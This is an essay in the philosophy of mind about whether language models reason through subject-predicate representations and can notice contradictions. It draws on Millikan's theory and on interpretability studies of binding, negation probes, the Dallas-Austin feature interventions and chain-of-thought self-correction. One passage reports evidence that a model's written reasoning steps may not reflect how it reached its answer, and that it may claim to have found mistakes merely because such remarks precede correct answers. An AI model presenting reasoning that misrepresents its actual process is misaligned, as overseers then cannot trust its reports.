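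Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses Millikan's theory to argue that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states about anything, because words depend for their meaning on a language that already exists. This fits Millikan's account of functions, since the word "wound" in a chatbot's answer copies many earlier uses that told people about wounds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, disagree because they think literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. But even if Grindrod is right, the question about reasoning stays open. The sentences in an encyclopedia are meaningful, but the encyclopedia cannot detect when two of them contradict each other.

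### What could expose a confused concept

Even if some of a model's states are about the world, the second kind of rationality requires a way to find out when a concept is confused. A model trained only on text seems to lack both of the ways Millikan describes. It never handles a cat or a rabbit, so failure in action cannot correct it as it corrects Rover. It also cannot look at the wound or put a second thermometer in the bath. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about truth. People can compare a sentence, directly or indirectly, with the state of affairs it describes, but a language model works entirely within a "quoted environment".

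This argument exaggerates the model's isolation from the world. Text records what people have observed and measured, and Millikan accepts that people can form judgments from testimony. But a thousand web pages may copy one mistake, so their agreement may not be good evidence that a claim is true.

Training also tests whether a model has confused two things. A model that treated Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the computer scientist as one person would make bad predictions about both, and training would adjust it until it distinguished them. But the training procedure makes this correction by comparing each prediction with the text, so the model need not detect a contradiction between its own judgments.

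Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding images to the training data is not enough to solve this problem. A model may learn only patterns in pixels, and they think CLIP, which learned from images and text, is unlikely to have states about the world. They also imagine a model that learns to predict complete recordings of what people sense and how they move. It would have far more information than any text contains, but all of it would come from people's interactions with the world rather than its own.

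Images may matter more for Millikan's purposes than for theirs, because she wants to know whether a thinker can identify one thing in several ways. A model might read a nurse's note saying that a wound has closed and then receive a photograph showing it still open. The model then has two ways to judge the same wound, and they can give different answers. They are not fully independent, however, if the model learned from captions what a closed wound looks like.

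A body helps only if success and failure affect the model. In the robot system SayCan, a language model broke instructions into simple steps and a separate controller carried them out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so having a body could not correct the model's concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and movement together. Training keeps some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot choose actions that work, which is close to the practical test of Rover's concepts.

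Tools bring a model closer to the chemist. A model that can run code can work out a sum in words and then compute it with a program, and a model that can search can compare what it recalls with a document. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. The model still has to treat them as contraries and respond to the conflict, and whether it does so is a question for the evidence on self-correction. Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether the content belongs to the model or to the whole loop of model and tools. The chemist depends on her instruments too, but she notices their disagreements herself.

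Training on checkable tasks adds another practical test, though an uneven one. It can expose a confused idea of what a line of code does, but is much less likely to expose a confusion between two emperors unless a task happens to require telling them apart. Most dead facts can be tested only against other texts.

### Failures with negation and reversal

Some of the sceptics' evidence does not depend on any theory of content. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze, in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2020), had models such as Google's BERT fill in the missing word in pairs like "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". The models did not distinguish the two, and might offer "fly" for both. The experiment shows a model can learn a lot about which words go together without learning what "not" does. A model that treats a sentence and its negation alike cannot use contradiction.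 However, BERT is much smaller than today's chatbots, and it learned to fill gaps, not to answer questions.

Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. In a second experiment, they asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 percent of the time, but only 33 percent of the time when the question named the parent and asked for the child.

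In Millikan's terms, this looks like a failure to recognise the same person through a different sign. But the models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure was in recalling facts from training. People have similar trouble reciting the alphabet backwards. Failing to recall a fact is different from failing to detect a contradiction, but it does limit which contradictions a model can detect. A model that cannot identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son as Tom Cruise will miss any conflict between what it has learned about her son and what it has learned about Cruise.

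Goldstein and Levinstein cite other, similar results against their own view. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on routes through a city. The models gave good directions, but the street map implied by their answers was incoherent, and they handled detours badly. The models were more like an animal that remembers paths than like Millikan's bee. GPT-4o and comparable models also failed on simple variants of Cheryl's birthday, a well-known logic puzzle, which suggests that they relied on memory of the original.

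Yet even GPT-3, an older model trained only on text, could learn something about how opposite directions relate. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave it small grids of digits, each containing a single 1, along with the direction in which the 1 lay. After examples that covered only northerly or easterly directions, it could answer for south and west. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) warns that a match between a model's structure and the world's does not by itself make the model's states represent the world, but takes seriously the possibility that some of them do.

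These experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures don't measure the error rates of models from late 2026. Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which offers a way round the reversal problem. A model asked for Pfeiffer's son could list likely actors and recall each one's mother, the direction in which it learned the facts, until it found a match. That would be a search by trial and error, which is what Millikan took most practical reasoning to be.

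## The case that language models reason with subject-predicate representations

The experiments on negation and reversal mostly record what models answer, and answers alone are weak evidence either way. Millière and Buckner borrow cognitive science's distinction between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, the ability the task is supposed to measure. A model can succeed because its training data contained a similar question, or fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability. They also describe a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because a model was trained to predict words, that is all it does. To find out what else it does, researchers alter a model's internal states and see how its answers change. The best evidence for subject-predicate representations comes from such experiments.

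### Keeping subjects and predicates apart

A thinker that represents things separately from their properties has to keep track of which property belongs to which thing. Suppose a model is given a text saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then has to name Bob's city. The model needs to link Bob to Thailand as well as represent all four names.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model records which person goes with which country by giving each person a tag and the matching country a corresponding tag. A tag is a list of numbers that the model adds to the list for the name or the country. The resulting list for a country is roughly *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*), where *f*(*a*) depends only on the country and *b*(*k*) only on the pair it belongs to.

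If this is right, swapping the tags should make the model mix up the two people. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first tag and the second by averaging over many examples. To swap the countries' tags, they added this difference to one country's state and subtracted it from the other's. Before the swap, a LLaMA model from Meta with about 30 billion parameters answered at least 99 percent of these questions correctly. Afterwards it answered at most 3 percent correctly, as expected if it now placed Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect. When the researchers swapped both sets, the changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97 percent. Adding random numbers instead made almost no difference.

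This comes close to meeting the first part of the criterion, since the researchers could change which country was paired with which person without changing either. The bee's dance doesn't allow this kind of change because it is always about nectar.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger later found a more complicated mechanism in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which studied nine models with longer lists of statements such as "Ann loves pie". The models partly looked up an answer by its position in the list. Looking up by position worked well near the beginning and end, but in the middle of a list of twenty it explained only about a fifth of one model's behaviour. The models also used the word in the question to find its partner, and followed a separate pointer to the answer itself. All of these routes start from the same sentence, so, unlike Millikan's agreement between methods, they cannot reveal that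 the sentence is false.

A model can also give correct answers without any such mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to continue patterns of arbitrary symbols. With words in place of the symbols, a network might see "dog cat cat" and then "pen cup", and the correct answer would be "cup". Li and Webb altered the internal state that encoded the pattern and counted how often the answer switched to "pen", the correct answer if the example had been "dog cat dog".

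The switch worked 98 percent of the time when any symbol could appear in any role during training, but almost never when each symbol always had the same role. With fixed roles, the network could rely on which symbols usually went where. Both kinds of network got nearly all the ordinary test problems right. Networks with a small vocabulary and fixed roles failed only when the researchers reversed the roles. In a second task, which required matching things with attributes, fixed roles reduced a similar intervention's success rate from 100 to 44 percent.

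High scores on familiar problems therefore do not show what kind of representation produced them. Large language models learn from far more varied data than these small networks did, which should favour the more general solution, but Li and Webb did not test whether the same holds in models that large.

### Texas as a middle term

Feng and Steinhardt's model could read in the prompt who lived where. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines a question that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, had to answer entirely from what it had learned in training. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

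A single artificial neuron usually contributes to many unrelated computations, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which are active only for one recognisable subject. They traced how these features affected one another and found that, in the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for "capital" together activated features that favoured saying "Austin".

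The copy could have been misleading, so the researchers tested this account on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital changed little, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they ran the Dallas sentence again with the Texas features suppressed and the California features activated, the model answered "Sacramento".

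Texas is the middle term in this inference, like the tree in the bee's route home. Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. If the model had only memorised the whole sentence, replacing Texas with California might have disrupted the answer or left it unchanged, but we would have no reason to expect California's capital.

The bee example shows that a middle term is not enough for the second kind of rationality. The Dallas experiment also shows that the state and the question about it are separate in the model. The researchers could change the state and the model would still name a capital, or they could stop it from naming a capital while the Texas features stayed active. They did not replace "capital" with another predicate, such as "governor", so the evidence is stronger for a replaceable subject than for a replaceable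 predicate.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. Their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. When they replaced Texas with something other than an American state, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly. The experiment is good evidence that a model can reason through a middle term, but it does not measure how often models do so.

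Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether models use representations at all or depend entirely on memorised text and a kind of randomised look-up table. Yetman argues that representations explain at least some of their behaviour. On this account, an internal state represents something if four conditions hold:

1. The state carries information about that thing.
2. The system can use the information.
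3. Using it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the thing, meaning that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt the behaviour.
4. The state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

A map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it represents the streets because it helps people navigate them. The Texas features seem to satisfy every condition except perhaps robustness, which is hard to establish from a few prompts. However, these conditions do not depend on what a state was selected to do, so they are easier to satisfy than Millikan's. The argument counts against the look-up table explanation, but Yetman leaves open whether models represent the world or only features of text.

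A further question is whether the steps between representations follow general rules. Millière and Buckner use Shea's distinction between steps that depend on particular contents, such as going from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat", and steps that work the same way whatever the content. Recalling that Austin is the capital of Texas has to depend on content, since no general rule would produce that fact, but combining it with the location of Dallas could follow a general rule.

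G. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that conflicting knowledge about the world can override it. People make a similar mistake when they accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, so this weakness does not show that models lack an ability that people have.

### What "not" does inside a model

Researchers have often studied negation with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something about a text from a model's internal state alone. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes to tell whether a statement a LLaMA model was reading was true or false. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 percent of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 percent of the time, which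 is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53 and 60 percent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in simple sentences.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. A model's internal state can be represented as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Bürger and colleagues found one direction in this space that corresponds to *t* and another that corresponds to the product *tp*. For affirmative statements *p* is +1, so *t* and *tp* are equal, and a probe trained only on such statements cannot distinguish them. For negated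 statements *t* and *tp* have opposite signs, so a probe that relies on *tp* gives the wrong answer.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that the result also depends on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did no better than chance on any topic in Llama-2-7B, but they succeeded on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model. Bao and colleagues counted anything above chance as a success, which is a lenient standard, but the trend suggests that some of the earlier failures came from the models, not the probes.

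Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed the process through all 32 layers of a Llama model. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes had the negated sentences almost exactly backwards. By the middle layers, they classified both kinds correctly. The early layers apparently represent whether the city and country go together, and later layers take account of the "not". Poulis and colleagues think Bürger and colleagues had observed the model partway through this process, because they had examined layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong.

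These results are much better for the models than BERT's failure to distinguish "Birds can" from "Birds cannot", but they don't generalise to every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues also used statements about how many cities on a list were in a given country. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, so this evidence is weaker than that from the Texas intervention.

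It is also unclear whether the models use contraries. A model might classify "Paris is not in Australia" as true because it represents Paris as being in France and treats the two locations as incompatible. Or it might classify "Paris is in Australia" as false because the two names rarely go together, and reverse that answer when the sentence contains "not". To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test pairings that are familiar but false, such as Sydney and "the capital of Australia".

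### Noticing a mistake

The Dallas experiment also created a conflict inside the model. After the swap, it had active features for both Dallas and California, although it had learned that Dallas is in Texas. It still answered "Sacramento". But this was a poor test of whether it could detect the conflict, because the researchers were suppressing the Texas features and the model had to answer immediately.

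A chain of thought gives a model more opportunity to catch contradictions, because it can read its earlier steps and try again when a later one conflicts with them. For example, a model might add a column of figures and get 340, add them in a different order and get 430, and then find that it had misread a digit. It has then reached two judgments about the same total, treated them as contraries and corrected the source of the error. If the written steps describe what happened, this is very close to what Millikan's man does when he finds the wound open.

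But the steps a model writes may not describe how it reached its answer. When a person works out a proof on paper, each line contributes to the next, but Millière and Buckner report evidence from Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) that this need not be true of models. The validity of a chain of thought can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and models sometimes do better after training on invalid or even nonsensical chains. A model might therefore write that it has found a mistake because such remarks often come before correct answers.

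The chain is still useful. Millière and Buckner also point out that writing one lets a model solve problems with more successive steps than it could manage in a single pass. To find out whether a correction matters, researchers could edit the text as Lindsey and colleagues edited the Texas features, changing the 430 to 530 and checking whether the rest of the calculation changed to match.

Written text can also leave out work a model has done. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break and activated one for "green", they changed which word was likely to end the second line. Doing the same at other points had no effect.

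The researchers found the model planning its rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. In those poems, the model had possible endings available before it wrote the words leading up to them, much as someone looking for a proof may start from its conclusion. However, choosing between two rhymes does not require noticing a contradiction.

### Searching for a proof

Mathematics is a harder test. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 6, 2026) presents a large set of new results that an internal model produced. In *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists more than a hundred groups of these results, including one on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions.

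Later that month, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. The key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang Liang, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

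These proofs are relevant to all three parts of the criterion. Mathematical statements attribute properties to things, and in Lean, proving that a statement is false means deriving a contradiction from it. To write a long proof that Lean accepts, a model has to use each symbol consistently and draw conclusions only from what it has assumed or already proved. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the model could not have looked them up. Familiar associations may still have helped, but they are a much less plausible explanation for proving a new theorem than for naming the capital of Texas.

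Finding the right auxiliary equation also resembles the search for a construction in Millikan's geometry example. But the published proof, like the practical syllogism, leaves out the search. It does not show how many constructions failed, or whether the model rejected them because it found contradictions or because a separate program scored them badly.

The Lean version came a day later, which suggests that Lean confirmed the argument and did not guide the search. If so, something in OpenAI's system had already removed the serious errors. The simplest explanation is that the model could recognise many of them itself, at least in mathematics.

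### Repairing an answer and repairing a concept

In Millikan's example, the man with the wound not only corrects an answer but also changes his mind about birchbalm, so he will expect something different next time. When a language model corrects itself in a chain of thought, the correction exists in the text and in the temporary states the model computes from it. The numbers it learned in training stay the same. For example, a model that credits Michael Jordan the basketball player with a paper by the computer scientist of the same name may correct the mistake after reading a document, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. A system that saves a note about the error can do better, but only if it finds and applies the note.

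Training can change a model lastingly. When developers reward chains of thought that end in correct answers, the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in them, including checking its work. It may also get better at recognising the things it reasons about. Millikan does not require thinkers to reflect on their concepts while correcting them, so an automatic change can still count as a correction.

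The difficulty is that the reward in this kind of training usually depends on a stored answer or an external test, so a conflict between two of the model's own judgments affects the training only if noticing it leads to a better result. Training that rewarded a model for reaching the same judgment by different methods would be closer to what Millikan has in mind. As with the chemist's thermometers, though, the methods would have to be independent, and a model may have learned both from the same texts.
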